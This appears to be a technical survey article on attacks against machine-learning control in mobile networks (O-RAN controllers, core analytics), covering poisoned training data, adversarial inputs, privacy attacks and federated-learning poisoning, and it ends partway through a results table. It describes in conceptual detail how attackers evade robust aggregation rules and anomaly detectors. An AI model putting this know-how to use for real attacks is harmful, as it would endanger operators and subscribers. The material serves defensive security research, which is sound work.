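# Attacks on the machine learning that controls telecommunications networks: poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and model inversion

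## How machine learning controls a mobile network

Mobile operators are beginning to use machine learning to make control decisions. A model trained on network measurements forecasts how busy a cell will be, or sets how much radio capacity each service gets, and software adjusts the network accordingly. An attacker can target the model by corrupting its training data, altering its inputs once it is in use, or inferring the underlying data from its outputs. The harm depends on where the measurements come from and which parts of the network change in response to the model's output.

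### Base stations, the core and O-RAN

A phone connects by radio to a base station, which serves one or more cells. A cell is the area that one radio carrier covers. The base stations and their software make up the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, which checks who a subscriber is, opens a data session and routes traffic to the internet. The RAN's scarce resource is spectrum, which base stations allocate in small units of frequency and time called physical resource blocks. The share of blocks in use is a common measure of how full a cell is.

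Traditionally, one supplier builds the whole base station. For this arrangement, the standards body 3GPP specified "self-organizing network" functions, in which the operator sets a performance target and the supplier's closed algorithm tunes the equipment to meet it. AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to change this. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as letting operators choose both the target and the algorithm, which an independent company could write.

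The alliance's architecture, O-RAN, splits the base station into parts that different vendors can supply. The radio unit is at the cell site and handles the radio frequencies and the lowest layer of signal processing. The distributed unit does the rest of the signal processing and decides which phone gets which resource blocks in each slot. The central unit sets up connections, manages handovers of phones from one cell to another, and passes user traffic to and from the core. The distributed and central units are software and can run on ordinary cloud servers.

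### Two controllers and a shared database

O-RAN supplements these units with two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), platforms that host control applications. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps and belongs to the operator's management system, which O-RAN calls service management and orchestration. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps and sits closer to the radio equipment. *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the alliance's specification as published by the European standards institute ETSI, gives typical control loop times of one second or more for the non-real-time RIC and about 10 milliseconds or more for the near-real-time RIC, with tasks above one second assigned to rApps. Tasks that need faster control, such as scheduling, stay inside the units themselves, although researchers have proposed a further class of application that would run there too.

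To steer traffic between cells, for example, an rApp analyzes trends across many cells and sets a load-balancing policy. An xApp then applies that policy to current readings when it picks a handover target for one user.

Inside the near-real-time RIC, a database and its shared data layer (SDL) manage access to readings from the RAN and to the output of the xApps (*Power-Efficient RAN Intelligent Controllers Through Optimized KPI Monitoring*, 2025). In the testbed of *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025), one xApp collects performance metrics and periodically writes them to the database, where other software reads them. A single stored reading can therefore feed several applications.

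### What the interfaces carry

Five open interfaces matter for the control applications.

| Interface | Joins | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Near-real-time RIC and the central and distributed units | Measurements up, control commands down |
| A1 | Non-real-time RIC and near-real-time RIC | Policies, extra context, model management |
| O1 | Management system and the O-RAN units it manages | Performance counters, alarms, configuration |
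| R1 | rApps and the non-real-time RIC | Data, model registration and training services |
| Y1 | Near-real-time RIC and authorized consumers | Read-only analytics about the RAN |

An xApp gets most of its information over E2, as key performance measurements (KPMs). The RIC subscribes to specific measurements, and the units then send reports at intervals or when a set condition occurs. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts KPMs by what they describe, such as a single device's throughput, the share of a cell's resource blocks in use, or the delay in a network slice (a share of the physical network reserved for one class of service). KPMs are aggregates over a time window, and the survey warns that aggregation can hide short events. The volume of data is modest. In *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), ten devices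 connected to a testbed produced an average of 3.5 megabits per second on E2, with updates every 250 milliseconds.

An A1 policy limits what an xApp may do but contains no radio commands. O1 supplies the slower, historical data that rApps mostly rely on.

Y1 is the least settled of the five interfaces. It can serve consumers outside the operator's trusted domain through an intermediate exposure function. ETSI requires the two sides to authenticate each other first, but the March 2026 version of its specification omits the framework for doing so. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* uses its own implementation of Y1 because the available open-source RICs did not support it.

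### The machine-learning vocabulary

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on recorded examples so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the wanted ones. For a model f with parameters θ that forecasts cell load, a common choice is the mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a stretch of past measurements, yᵢ is the load that followed, and the sum runs over N examples. Inference means applying the trained model to new measurements, normally with the parameters fixed.

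A classifier is a model that outputs a category. One xApp in the survey by Mayhoub and colleagues uses 17 KPMs to sort a device's traffic into four types, including mobile broadband and traffic that needs very low delay.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes a state (the current measurements), takes an action (a new split of capacity, for instance) and receives a reward, a number that its designer has defined to express what the operator wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method is attractive because nobody has to label the best action for every network state, and because it accounts for the later effects of a decision as well as the immediate ones. The same xApp for assigning phones to cells can learn to maximize total throughput or to balance load, depending on how its designer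 defines the reward.

In federated learning, several participants, such as sites or operators, train one model together. Each trains on its own data and shares only its model updates, which a coordinator typically combines.

### One loop: switching off a quiet cell

Energy saving is the easiest control loop to follow, and operators have a strong reason to want it. *Scalable machine learning-based approaches for energy saving in densely deployed Open RAN* (2026) attributes 73–77% of a network's energy use to base stations, up from about 57% roughly a decade ago. Busy districts often have two layers of cells. Coverage cells serve the whole area and stay on, while capacity cells carry extra traffic at busy times and may use power at night while serving almost no one.

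*ONDT* (2026) runs the loop on a digital twin, a software replica of a network. The units report resource-block use and user throughput over E2, and an xApp makes the readings available to an rApp. A model in the rApp takes recent block use at the selected sites and infers whether a capacity cell can stay off for the next control period without degrading traffic. If so, the rApp issues an energy-saving policy over A1. Switching the cell back on involves no machine learning. The rApp monitors user throughput, and the cell comes back on when throughput breaches the outage limit, so a wrong decision to keep it off can last until users have already noticed worse service.

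In the BeGREEN Intelligence Plane, described in *Demo* (2026), an energy-saving xApp turns the policy into commands over E2. A second xApp hands over the phones that the cell was serving, and a conflict-avoidance mechanism keeps the process orderly. On an emulated RAN, this saved up to 40% of energy with no effect on service quality. *ONDT* does not evaluate the quality of its model or the trade-off between energy and service, so neither source shows how much energy a live network would save.

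In practice, applications can conflict. For example, a traffic-steering xApp may send users to a cell that an rApp is emptying. Mayhoub and colleagues describe a multi-vendor system, validated on a commercial Vodafone dataset, in which A1 policies stop the steering xApp from using cells that are candidates for switching off.

Once the capacity cell is off, it reports no traffic, and block use rises in the coverage cell, which now serves its users. The operator adds these readings to the history used to train the next version of the model. Chih-Lin I and colleagues describe similar feedback for a model that shrinks an antenna array instead of switching off a whole cell. In their example, the operator receives energy and service-quality measurements over O1 and uses them to judge the energy saving and decide whether the model needs an update.

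The model's decisions thus shape its future training data, which can cause errors even without an attacker. If the model wrongly turns a cell off at six every evening, the record will show no evening traffic in that cell, only congestion in neighboring ones. A model carelessly retrained on that record could learn that nobody needs the cell in the evening.

### Analytics in the core

The core network has a separate function for machine learning, the network data analytics function (NWDAF), which 3GPP adopted in 2017. It collects data from other core functions and supplies statistics or predictions to the functions that subscribe to them. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) explains its two logical parts: the model training logical function, which trains models, and the analytics logical function, which performs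 inference and publishes the results. An NWDAF may contain either or both, so a model can be trained in one installation and run in another.

Their prototype runs a closed control loop in the core, much as the cell-switching rApp does in the RAN. The function that forwards subscribers' traffic sends usage reports to the NWDAF at the interval the NWDAF requests, such as every second. An analysis engine requests a suitable model from a provisioning service, receives an address at which to run it, and reports devices whose behaviour looks abnormal. The session management function, which opens and closes data sessions, disconnects the devices the engine reports, so a false alarm cuts off a paying customer.

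The prototype runs on two open-source cores, Open5GS and OpenAirInterface. Only one of the six earlier NWDAF implementations compared with it acted on its own analytics. The comparison covers research software and doesn't measure what operators run.

### What operators run today

Less of this is deployed than the volume of research might suggest. Open RAN equipment is in commercial service, and Chih-Lin I and colleagues cite the 5G network that DISH built from scratch and Vodafone's introduction of Open RAN into its existing network. But they write that the controllers, or RICs, are in use hosting rApps and xApps "in operator labs and research testbeds".

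The slow loop is closer to operational use than the fast one. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* lists AT&T, Vodafone, Telstra and Swisscom among the early adopters of Ericsson's management platform, for which Ericsson and others supply rApps. An operator can adopt the platform without letting an rApp's model run cells unattended. In the same article, James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia says that many companies claim to provide rApps but only a few have shown production-level deployments over O-RAN-compliant interfaces. His remark should be treated with some caution because he made it while praising an Ericsson product, though Ericsson also concedes in the article that the maturity of the R1 interface may vary between platforms.

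Newer kinds of rApp are still being tested. Vivo Brazil, which has about 103 million connections, is testing one that staff instruct in ordinary language. Aira Technologies (2026) reports in a press release that an rApp written by generative AI ran on Ericsson's platform in 2025, in a test environment representative of AT&T's network.

*AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Optus, working with a single supplier, Ericsson, claims gains in its live network from machine learning in coverage prediction and link adaptation (matching the transmission format to the quality of the radio link). In the same article, SK Telecom cautions that scaling such functions across several vendors' equipment remains a challenge. Singtel has tested an AI-powered RAN in a live network, according to *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (TelecomTV, 2026). In September 2026, Orange was still preparing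 a live test of Nokia's platform (Blackman, 2026, *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing*). Nokia is preparing its AI-RAN for 2027 (Blackman, 2026, *Nokia preps AI-RAN in 2027, 100% spectral gains in 2028*).

Reinforcement-learning controllers seem furthest from routine use. Lu and colleagues list the obstacles: measurements arrive late and in aggregate, independently written applications act on the same resources, and a controller trained in a simulator meets conditions in a real network that the simulator lacked. They want runtime monitoring and a way to roll back a bad controller in place before operators rely on these controllers.

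## How attacks on a learned model differ from conventional network attacks

Many attacks on networks that use machine learning don't depend on the learning. Cutting the power to a server, for example, stops a cell-switching rApp along with every other program on that server. The test is whether the attack would still work if a fixed rule written by an engineer replaced the trained model. If it would, the attack is conventional; otherwise, it exploits something the model learned or the process by which it learned.

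*Open RAN Security* (2022) makes a similar distinction based on architecture, classifying several threats as specific to O-RAN because O-RAN explicitly includes machine learning. This classification is too narrow because the NWDAF in the core network also trains models.

### Four cases

A jammer that transmits enough noise to drown out a phone's signal prevents the base station from decoding it, whatever software controls the network. A stolen administrator password also works whether or not the network uses a learned model, because the thief can switch cells off directly. Ericsson's vendor paper *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* classifies such break-ins as threats to the environment in which a model runs. It adds that an intruder using ordinary weaknesses could compromise a model without knowing it was there.

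A correctly signed but false measurement is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker controls a distributed unit and makes it report false throughput over E2. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately simple xApp that gives a user one more resource block for every X megabits per second that the user's throughput falls below what it should be. This rule is not learned, but a false reading still changes the allocation. The false measurement on its own is therefore a conventional attack on data integrity. It becomes an attack on a learned model if the operator later trains on the false record, or if the attacker chose the false value by studying how a model responds.

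The fourth case is a small change to a classifier's input, calculated to cause an error. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), a malicious xApp alters stored data so that a legitimate xApp's neural network misclassifies it. The attacker calculates which small change moves the input across the boundary between two of the neural network's categories. If the legitimate xApp used a fixed interference threshold instead, the same change would usually be just a little noise.

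Such an alteration has to fit its target closely. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked an interference classifier with alterations that were computed on five different models and capped at the same size. The classifier's accuracy afterwards ranged from 22% to 97%, depending on which model had supplied the alteration, so the size of an alteration is a poor guide to the damage it does.

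This test does not cleanly separate attacks on learned models from conventional ones. An attacker who knows a threshold set by an engineer can also make a small, calculated change to a reading that is already close to it. However, the engineer can look up the threshold and work out which readings are at risk, while a neural network's boundary depends on dozens of measurements and nobody has written it down.

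Some radio attacks are also partly conventional and partly specific to learned models. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes a jammer that transmits only during the short period when a 5G system listens for radar before using a shared band. This uses less energy than jamming the data and is harder to notice. The target is a deep-learning radar detector, but a fixed detector that only measured energy could also mistake the jammer for radar. The attack depends on learning only to the extent that shaping or timing the signal to suit the particular model makes it more successful.

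A model trained on corrupted data stays faulty even after the operator expels the attacker, until someone retrains it on clean data or restores an earlier version. With conventional attacks, by contrast, an operator can cancel a stolen password, and a jammed signal returns when the jamming stops.

### What a signature proves

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent it, and an integrity check shows whether anyone changed it on the way. None of these checks whether the message matches the actual state of the network. If a base station signs a report that a cell is empty, the signature shows that the base station sent the report, but the cell may still be full.

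Alimohammadi and colleagues consider two routes for false measurements. An intruder could alter reports as they cross the E2 interface, or a compromised unit could send false reports itself. Properly deployed cryptography blocks the first attack but not the second, because the compromised unit holds valid keys.

O-RAN's security requirements include operator-signed certificates, encrypted connections, integrity checks on application packages and other access controls. Gajjar and colleagues explain that an application can pass all of these and still misbehave, because someone may have put malicious code into the package before it was signed, or the code may lie dormant until the application is running. They compare the problem to phone app stores, where malicious apps get through despite vetting, and note that most RIC implementations do not monitor applications after installation.

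False or misleading data can also enter before any network equipment signs it. A phone can send a false report to an uncompromised base station, which passes it on. A radio transmitter can add its own signal to the air. The receiver then measures the combined signal correctly, but the model produces a wrong result from that measurement.

### Poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general classification of attacks on machine learning, which applies to telecommunications without much adjustment. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, begin with the stage at which the attack happens. For a model f with parameters θ, their three main classes look like this:

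- **Poisoning** happens during training. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model itself, so that the operator ends up with the wrong θ.
- **Evasion** happens after training. θ stays as it was, but the attacker changes an input x to x + δ, where δ is usually small, so that f(x + δ; θ) differs from f(x; θ).
- **Privacy attacks** also come after training. The attacker uses access to the model to learn about its training data, or about θ.

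Poisoning and attacks that expose training data work only against a learned model, because a fixed rule has no training process to corrupt and no training data to reveal. Whether an evasion attack depends on learning has to be judged case by case, as described above. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar line by leaving attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity classifications.

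Attacks on a learned model can be sorted by whether the attacker wants to violate the availability of the system, the integrity of its outputs, or privacy. Poisoning can serve either of the first two aims. An attacker might ruin a load forecaster's accuracy everywhere, or make it wrong about one cell at one hour. A backdoor needs access during both training and use, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it to the model.

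The classification lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs the model receives in use. The fifth is the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can alter training examples but cannot choose their labels. Such an attacker could change the recorded measurements of a quiet cell, but not the label that marks it as quiet.

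*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) applies the same ideas to O-RAN and identifies seven threats. Most of its examples concern a model that predicts the quality a user would get from each cell. An attacker might make the model classify an excellent signal as poor, or corrupt it so that it sends every user to one cell. A privacy attack might reveal that a particular device had once connected to a particular cell. The paper also includes resource exhaustion, in which the attacker's inputs slow the model down. NIST recognizes this too, as an attack on availability after training, so the categories of poisoning, evasion and privacy do not quite cover every attack.

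One attack can combine several classes of attack. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who tampers with data to find out who is in the training set. The attacker alters one user's stored data, then watches whether the network's traffic-steering decisions change. A change would suggest that the model had been learning from that user.

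Vassilev and colleagues note that modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Most defences for these algorithms are in use because they have worked in tests so far, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Two meanings of "poisoning"

Telecommunications papers do not always use NIST's terms. Alimohammadi and colleagues use "KPI poisoning" to mean tampering with measurements that an already trained system is about to use. Gajjar and colleagues call their attacks "data poisoning via inference data access", although the attacks do not change the target's parameters and the paper's title calls them evasion.

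Here, "poisoning" means corrupting the data a model learns from. Altering the input to a trained model is "evasion" if the attacker is targeting the model's behaviour, and "false data" if not. The difference between poisoning and altering inputs matters when choosing a defence, because cleaning the training set protects against poisoning but does not protect a sound model from altered inputs.

An attacker who writes a single false record to the database can cause both an error in use and poisoning. The near-real-time RIC may act on the record within a second, and the operator may then archive it and train next month's model on it.

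### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's options depend heavily on their position. The table lists the O-RAN threat actors from Habler and colleagues, who aligned their list with the O-RAN Alliance's threat analysis. It adds positions from the papers above and from *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* (Karbalaee Motalleb, Benzaïd and colleagues, 2024), which covers federated learning. The goals are typical, and an attacker in any row may have others.

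| Position | What the attacker can change or see | Knowledge of the model | Typical goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User device | Its own behaviour and reports; how the network treats it | The task and the kind of data used | Change decisions about itself or its cell |
| Radio transmitter | Adds a signal over the air; sees only what it can receive | Whatever it can infer by listening | Cut throughput or pass as a legitimate device |
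| Compromised base station unit | The measurements it sends | Little or none needed | Cause bad handovers or capacity decisions |
| Malicious xApp or rApp | Shared measurements, which it may also be able to write; other applications' outputs | From inputs and outputs alone to nearly everything | Force harmful control decisions or copy a model |
| Supplier of software, hardware, data or models | Training data, code or the model itself | Often complete | Plant a backdoor, or unknowingly give someone else a way in |
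| Outside consumer of analytics | Reads the analytics it is allowed to receive | Outputs only | Build a surrogate model or time a jamming attack |
| Federated participant | Its own updates; the shared model | The shared model's parameters | Corrupt the joint model or infer others' data |

An attacker who can only transmit radio signals has the least control over the model. Sagduyu and colleagues list four limits on such an attacker. The attacker's receiver is in a different place from the target's, so it hears different signals and interference. The model's output stays inside the network, so the attacker has to guess it from later transmissions. The attacker can add to the signals already on the air but cannot replace them. The two receivers may also use different hardware and so produce different inputs. An experiment that gives the attacker exact control over the model's input leaves out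 all four limits.

Application developers differ in what they know and can alter, so one table row can't fully describe them. In Habler and colleagues' analysis, someone who controls only the data-collection component knows just the raw data. Someone who controls the component that trains the model knows the processed training set and the model's settings, and can alter the data. Suppliers lower in the stack, such as those providing the container software or the servers, could reach every application running on their product. These companies need not be hostile themselves, because an outsider can compromise a supplier and enter the operator's network through the supplier's next update.

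Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the target model completely. Karbalaee Motalleb and colleagues consider that less realistic because full knowledge is hard to get. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. Both positions are reasonable, but the success rate in a white-box experiment is a poor estimate of how often an outsider with a radio would succeed.

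### Would such an attacker bother with the model?

Much of the O-RAN research assumes a malicious xApp that can already write to the controller's database. An attacker with that access seems to have simpler ways to do harm.

Dayaratne and colleagues provide the best support for this objection, though they do not raise it themselves. Their malicious xApp can read and write the SDL and send control signals to base station units. They describe how, besides attacking machine learning, it could exploit an unencrypted management connection to shut units down, flood the RIC's message router with requests until legitimate applications could no longer subscribe to data, or send out false routing tables to cut applications off from one another. An attacker who can do all that and wants an outage has little reason to compute a small, careful alteration to a throughput reading.

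One difference is that an attacker may need only permission to write measurements, not permission to issue commands. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of an rApp that cleans and aggregates measurements for other applications. It needs permission to write data but not to control cells. By slightly altering the figures it passes on, it could lead a power-saving rApp to switch off cells that the first rApp has no permission to control.

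This answer holds only if permission to write measurements is separate from permission to issue commands. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) justifies its assumption of full database access by citing findings that O-RAN databases lack robust authentication and authorization. Controls that weak may not keep the attacker away from the commands either. Attacking the model makes most sense when the operator has locked down the commands but given too many users or programs write access to measurements.

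These attacks also cause harm through legitimate commands. When the power-saving rApp switches off a busy cell, the order comes from the right application over the right interface. A filter that blocks commands from unauthorized applications would let the order through, and an investigator who reads the command log would find only the trusted rApp. The log of database writes might identify the culprit, if the operator keeps one and checks it.

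A model's bad decision can also pass for ordinary error. Operators expect forecasts and classifiers to be wrong sometimes, but they investigate when a base station shuts down without warning. To get past anomaly detection models, the attacker in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* swaps characters in messages for ones that look almost the same, rather than deleting or openly corrupting the messages. Gajjar and colleagues argue that slow control loops suit this approach because a non-real-time controller may decide only every few minutes or hours, and small errors can add up over a long period.

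It is less certain how well such an attack would evade detection. Researchers usually call an alteration stealthy because it is small by some mathematical measure, but a monitor might still detect it. In the emulation by Alimohammadi and colleagues, a detector's success rate at spotting false measurements rose from 62% to 99% as it examined longer sequences of reports. But the false values were random, so the 99% does not apply to an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses values to evade it.

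The objection therefore holds for the most powerful attackers in this literature. If an xApp can send commands and shut units down, the operator should fix that before working on the robustness of its classifiers. Ericsson likewise treats conventional controls as the first layer of defence. The objection also applies to some of the privacy threats. One way Dayaratne and colleagues suggest for learning whether a user was in the training data is to search the SDL for leftover training records, which is closer to ordinary data theft than to an attack on a model.

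This argument is much weaker for attackers who never had database access. A phone, a radio transmitter or a participant in federated learning can influence a model from its normal place in the system, in some cases without compromising any of the operator's equipment. The model therefore gives such attackers a way to affect decisions they could not otherwise reach.

### Telling an attack from drift

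Models can also become less accurate when nobody is attacking them. When a new housing estate changes the evening peak, or a software upgrade changes how a base station counts its users, a forecasting model trained on last year's data starts to make larger errors. This mismatch between the data a model receives and the data it learned from is called drift. NIST's classification excludes inaccuracy that arises without an adversary.

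An attack differs from an ordinary change in the network because somebody caused it to alter the model's behaviour, but the measurements alone may not reveal that. A detector that flags unusual readings will flag a football crowd as readily as a forged report. It helps more to compare the readings with independent evidence. If a cell has become busier, traffic through the core should have risen as well. If only the reported load has changed, a faulty counter or tampering is more likely. The comparison fails where the attacker has changed the real conditions, for instance by using a group of phones to generate traffic.

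An operator has to determine whether drift or an attack is causing a model's errors before reacting, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data. If an attacker has been falsifying that data, retraining will poison a model that had until then only received bad inputs.

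## Poisoned training data in forecasting models and shared training

An operator that retrains a load forecaster every week gives anyone who can falsify readings a new chance every week. How much the attacker gains depends on how far a limited amount of false data can move the trained model. Researchers write this as one optimization problem nested inside another:

max over P in C of A(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimizes L(θ; D ∪ P)

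D is the genuine training data, and P is the set of false records that the attacker adds to it. C is the range of choices open to the attacker, for example no more than 50 records, each with a load between 0% and 100%. L is the ordinary training loss, so θ*(P) is the set of parameters the operator gets by training on the genuine and false records together. A is the attacker's score for the trained model, usually its error on the predictions the attacker wants to spoil. The operator solves the inner problem without knowing about P, and the attacker takes this training into account when solving the outer problem.

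Finding the exact best set of false records takes a lot of computation because each candidate set requires another training run. Habler and colleagues explain that attackers instead follow gradients, which show how a small change to a false record would change the trained model. The attacker needs the model's settings, the training data and write access to that data. An attacker who knows less can calculate the gradients on a surrogate model trained on similar data, and hope that the same false records also work on the real model.

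A simple forecaster shows how much the limits in C constrain an attacker. Suppose it predicts only a cell's load at 6 pm and trains on squared error, so its best prediction is the average of past readings. After 27 evenings at 60% load, it predicts 60%. Three false evenings at 0% lower that to 54%. If the operator switches the cell off when the forecast falls below 20%, the attacker needs 55 false evenings, about twice the number of real ones, because no reading can go below zero. It can be easier to shift a neural network's prediction at one particular point, but the false measurements must still pass as real ones.

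### General damage, chosen errors and labels

In the formula, A represents the attacker's goal, which is either general damage (the average error over all cells and hours) or a chosen error (one cell at one hour). With a chosen error, the model can stay accurate elsewhere, so an operator who checks only overall accuracy before deployment may well approve it. A backdoor also causes a chosen error, but only when a trigger is present.

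Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change the labels, which are the answers a model learns to give. In label flipping, the attacker changes the label but not the measurements, for instance by marking an excellent signal as poor. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the measurements slightly and leaves a label that still looks correct. Checking labels by hand will catch many flipped labels but probably few clean-label records.

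This distinction works less well in forecasting, because each label is the next reading in the series, not something a person writes. An attacker who falsifies a reading therefore also changes a label. The same reading then serves as an input for predicting later hours. If the model uses the previous 24 hourly readings, one false reading appears among the inputs of 24 training examples and as the label of a 25th.

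### From a phone's signal to the training set

Networks are exposed to poisoning because their models need fresh data, and subscribers' devices help to produce it. Jeon and Pack (2023), in *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation*, note that the NWDAF collects data continuously and can therefore update its models periodically. Their example model predicts a device's throughput from its location, signal strength and past throughput. If the prediction falls, the core can give that device a higher quality level and reserve more resources for it. An attacker who trained this model to underestimate certain devices' throughput would get them better service and leave fewer resources for other users. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) raises a similar concern about models that divide capacity between network slices.

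Habler and colleagues trace the route in most detail, for traffic steering. In the open-source controller they studied, a monitoring xApp stores measurements of devices and cells, an anomaly-detection xApp flags devices with unusual service quality, and a steering xApp decides whether to move them to another cell. The poisoning would go as follows:

1. Compromised phones change their own behaviour so that the measurements of their signals mislead the models.
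2. The models flag the wrong devices and misjudge signal quality.
3. The system stores the misleading measurements together with the wrong classifications.
4. The operator retrains on this record to keep the models accurate.
5. The new model misjudges the phones of ordinary subscribers.

Habler and colleagues argued for this sequence but tested only an evasion attack that corresponds roughly to its first two steps. Working offline on a fixed dataset from a simulator, they found measurements that are excellent by expert thresholds but that the trained classifier rates as poor. They did not retrain any model, so they did not measure the harm to other subscribers. They could not have run the whole loop, because the software release they used supplied no live data and lacked the xApp that predicts quality in other cells.

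Their proposed white-box, gradient-based attack by compromised phones also conflicts with their own list of threat actors, in which a phone cannot see the model's parameters. The classifier they attacked was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which has no gradient to follow. A real attacker would have to use a surrogate model or trial and error, and would need enough phones to have an effect among everyone else's. Mayhoub and colleagues therefore describe the threat as coming from botnets of compromised devices. One response proposed in their survey combines an xApp that rates the risk of each device, another that detects misbehaviour, and an rApp that manages recovery.

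The strongest part of the argument is that a system using its own classifications as training labels stores the model's wrong answers along with the misleading readings, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the labels.

### Poisoning a shared model

Federated learning leaves no central training set for the operator to inspect. *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks* (2020) describes a version for the core in which network functions train on their local data and send model updates to the NWDAF, which combines them. As with signed measurements, protecting the messages in transit does not stop a compromised function from sending a false update. Jeon and Pack suggest federated training among several NWDAFs to relieve the central one, but leave this to future work.

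In each round the server usually averages the models that its n participants return:

θ(t+1) = (1/n) Σ θᵢ(t)

Here θᵢ(t) is what participant i returns in round t, and θ(t+1) is the shared model for the next round. A hostile participant can poison its own data and train normally, or skip the training and write the update directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, call the second method model poisoning. The simple forecaster above was protected because a load reading has to lie between empty and full, but model poisoning has no such limit because an update can be any number.

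Suppose ten base stations each send an update for a single parameter of a shared model. Nine honest stations send +1 and a hostile one sends −20. The average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the hostile station has reversed the direction of the shared update. If it sent −2,000 instead, the average would be −199.1. The median, the middle value when all ten are in order, is +1 in both cases.

The median is one of several robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of extreme updates when combining them. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) reviews the main rules.

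| Rule | How the server combines the updates | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | An honest majority |
| Trimmed mean | Drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | Dropping at least as large a share as the attacker controls |
| Krum | Keeps the one whole update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | Honest updates that resemble each other, and a good guess at the number of attackers |
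| Bulyan | Selects a group of updates much as Krum does, then takes their trimmed mean | The same guess |
| FLTrust | Gives more weight to updates that agree with the server's own trusted data | Trusted data that represents the whole network |

All of them need to look at updates one by one, which conflicts with privacy schemes that show the server only the total.

### Staying inside the normal spread

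Attackers have designed updates to get past each of these rules. Li and colleagues describe one attack in which the attacker measures the average and spread of updates from the participants it controls, then shifts its own updates by a moderate multiple of that spread, so they look like those of a slightly unusual participant. In other attacks, the attacker estimates which way the honest updates will move the model, then searches for the updates that push it furthest the other way while still passing Krum or surviving the trimming.

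These attacks work better when honest participants send different values, as cells do. Suppose the nine honest stations serve different districts and return −3, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Their mean and median are both 1. Three hostile stations then join and each return −3, the same value as one of the honest stations. The median of the twelve values falls to 0.5, and a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end falls to 0.

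The server cannot discard −3 as an outlier without also discarding the honest station's value. That station may be next to a stadium and have traffic unlike any other cell's. If the server always filters it out, the shared forecaster learns least about unusual cells like this one, which are the hardest to forecast.

Sheikhi and colleagues try to solve this by having the server keep a reputation score for each participant across rounds. In each round, the server measures how far every update lies from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Participants lose reputation and weight if their updates are often far from the median, but lose little for a single odd round. They tested the method on traffic from a 5G testbed with ten participants, 70% of them hostile. It reached 98.66% accuracy, compared with 96.15% for Bulyan, 71.24% for the median and 23.73%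 for Krum.

These numbers are less useful to an operator than they look, partly because the task was detecting intrusions, which is quite different from controlling cells. If seven out of ten participants are hostile and agree with each other, they can also control the geometric median, so the method probably succeeded because the simulated attackers pushed the model in different directions. In six of the nine comparisons, the reported p-values are above the usual 0.05 limit, although the text claims statistical significance against every other rule. Li and colleagues also describe an attacker that exploits reputation by behaving well until the server trusts it, attacking for a while, and then behaving well again.

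### Fake base stations in a traffic forecast

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much closer to network control in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*. They used Telecom Italia's records of mobile internet traffic in Milan, which divide the city into 10,000 squares about 235 metres wide. They treated each square as one base station, picked 100 at random, and simulated federated training of a model that forecasts the next period's traffic.

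The attacker adds fake base stations to the shared training. The attacker has no genuine traffic data, does not know which aggregation rule the server uses, and sees only the initial and current shared models. The fake stations return updates that pull the shared model towards a base model chosen in advance. Without an attack, the forecaster's mean absolute error was 0.211. When fakes made up 20% of the stations, the error reached 100, the cap on the reported values, under plain averaging and under seven defences, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust.

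The share of hostile stations made a large difference. With the median as the server's rule, the mean absolute errors were:

| Hostile share | Five older attacks | Fake-station attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.213–0.221 | 0.229 |
| 10% | 0.213–0.220 | 0.258 |
| 20% | 0.216–0.269 | 100 (cap) |
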